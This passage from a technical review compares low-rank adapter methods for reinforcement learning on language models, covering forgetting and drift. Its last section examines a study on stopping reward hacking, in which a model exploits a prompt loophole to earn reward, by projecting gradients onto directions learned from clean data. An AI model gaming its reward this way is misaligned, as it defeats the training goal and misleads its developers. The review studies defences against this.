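| GeoRA | 34.0 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 24.5 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

GeoRA beat LoRA by almost three points on mathematics for both models. Its lead over full training is at most 0.3 points, which is too small to interpret without margins of error. PiSSA and MiLoRA also beat LoRA here, so they don't always fail in RL. In a separate stress test at a learning rate of 0.00005, PiSSA's reward crashed around step 220, just as its KL divergence from the starting model shot up. This fits the explanation based on step size.

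In further tests on a 4-billion-weight model, GeoRA's choice of starting directions seemed to help modestly. GeoRA averaged 25.4 on mathematics, compared with 24.6 when the adapter started from random values and 23.4 when it started from the weakest pieces of W_Geo.

Zhang and colleagues say that GeoRA imposes a hard constraint that keeps training within the chosen subspace. It doesn't, because B and A can move anywhere once training begins. If they end as B′ and A′, the total change is

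$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\left(B'A'-BA\right)$$

which can have a rank of up to 2r, or 32 in these runs. The possible updates are those of ordinary LoRA at the same rank, all shifted by one fixed matrix. GeoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA therefore influence the route that training takes, but they don't confine it more tightly than ordinary LoRA does.

### What constrained training preserves

Before the work on RL, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found one way low-rank training can cause forgetting. LoRA often adds "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions that don't resemble any in the pretrained matrix. Weakening them after training hardly changed performance on the new task but considerably improved the model's predictions on pretraining text. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task, but over a sequence of tasks the intruder dimensions accumulated and LoRA forgot more.

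A new direction can rank among the strongest only if the update is large enough. The updates in Cai and colleagues' RL runs, with an average size of 0.01, are probably far too small. But LoRA uses higher learning rates, and Zhang and colleagues measured much larger changes. Their measure compares the singular values of a matrix before and after training:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{\lVert\sigma(W')-\sigma(W)\rVert}{\lVert\sigma(W)\rVert}$$

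The relative shift in singular values was 0.21 for LoRA on Llama and 0.24 on Qwen, compared with about 0.09 and 0.10 for GeoRA and about 0.4 for PiSSA. The singular values can't shift by more than the size of the update, so these LoRA updates must have been at least a fifth as large as the original weight matrices. If the figures are right, RL through an adapter can change the weights far more than full RL usually does, and intruder dimensions are possible.

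The benchmark scores don't show the damage that such large changes might suggest. LoRA did better than full training on HumanEval and MMLU for both models. This may be partly because LoRA learned less mathematics, but that can't explain GeoRA's higher scores on these tests, since GeoRA matched full training on mathematics. The programming results are noisy, since LoRA's 4.3-point lead for Qwen is seven of HumanEval's 164 problems. Zhang and colleagues also don't give the starting models' scores, so the differences could come from forgetting during full training or from the adapters improving these abilities.

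Rank may also affect how far a model's behaviour drifts. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) found that divergence from the starting model increased with the adapter's rank in short, exploratory runs with models of 1 to 3 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of divergence predicts forgetting, so lower ranks might reduce it, though this is an inference from two separate studies.

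None of these studies measured IFEval scores or refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did measure refusals in models with adapters, but they used SFT to train the adapters to refuse. Measuring both after reinforcement learning through a rank-1 adapter would help test Ye and colleagues' claim directly, because the update would have no remainder. If an instruction-tuned model learned mathematics this way and kept its IFEval score and its refusals, they wouldn't need a remainder to protect them. If it lost them while a model with all its weights trained kept them, the claim would gain some support, although the difference might also come from the size of the update. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues trained with rank-16 adapters, would be a suitable starting model.

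### Keeping RL on a trusted direction

A constraint might also prevent a model from learning something harmful, such as reward hacking, where it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the training set-up instead of doing the intended task. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's weights keep moving in much the same direction while it learns the real task, and that hacking requires a change of direction.

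They first train the model briefly with supervision on clean data and decompose the resulting update of each matrix. They keep its K strongest output directions, U, with singular values σ₁ to σ_K. During RL, they replace each gradient G with

$$G^{\parallel}=U\Lambda U^{\top}G,\qquad \Lambda_{ii}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j}$$

This removes every part of the gradient that would move the output outside the clean directions, and gives more weight to the stronger of those directions. It does not constrain the input side. With K = 1 and ordinary gradient descent, every step has the same output direction, so the whole RL update is a rank-1 matrix, like the update from a rank-1 adapter with a frozen output vector. Adam rescales each entry separately, so its update would partly leave the clean subspace.

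Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. They measured drift by comparing the leading output direction of the update at step 20 with the one at step 80. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run. It was roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, and fell below 0.1 in the worst layers of some matrix types.

The drift may be a result of learning the loophole rather than a cause of the hacking. The ordinary RL model was already exploiting the loophole heavily by about step 50, between the two checkpoints, and a model that learns a second, different skill would probably change direction too.

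The projection is a better test because it intervenes in training. The table gives the true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured on problems without the loophole. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation are existing ways of stabilising training.

| Method | Peak | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
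| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, the models without projection could no longer earn any reward honestly, while the projected ones were still almost at their peaks. This is a large effect, but some of the protection may fail soon after the last measurement in the table. If the stated batch size counts answers, each step covers 256 problems, so two passes take about 190 steps. Deng and colleagues report that the models with K = 5 and K = 10 avoided hacking until step 200, and that only the model with K = 1 avoided it for the full 400 steps.

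It is also unclear how much the projected models learned, because Deng and colleagues don't give the starting model's true reward. If it was already close to 0.5, the projection may have prevented hacking mainly by preventing most learning. They didn't try projecting onto random directions, which would show whether the clean directions matter or whether any tight constraint delays hacking.

The method needs some data without the loophole, so a developer must at least know where the loophole is absent. Deng and colleagues call their workshop paper preliminary, and it covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one loophole. The projection would not block a loophole that the model could exploit by moving its outputs along the clean directions.
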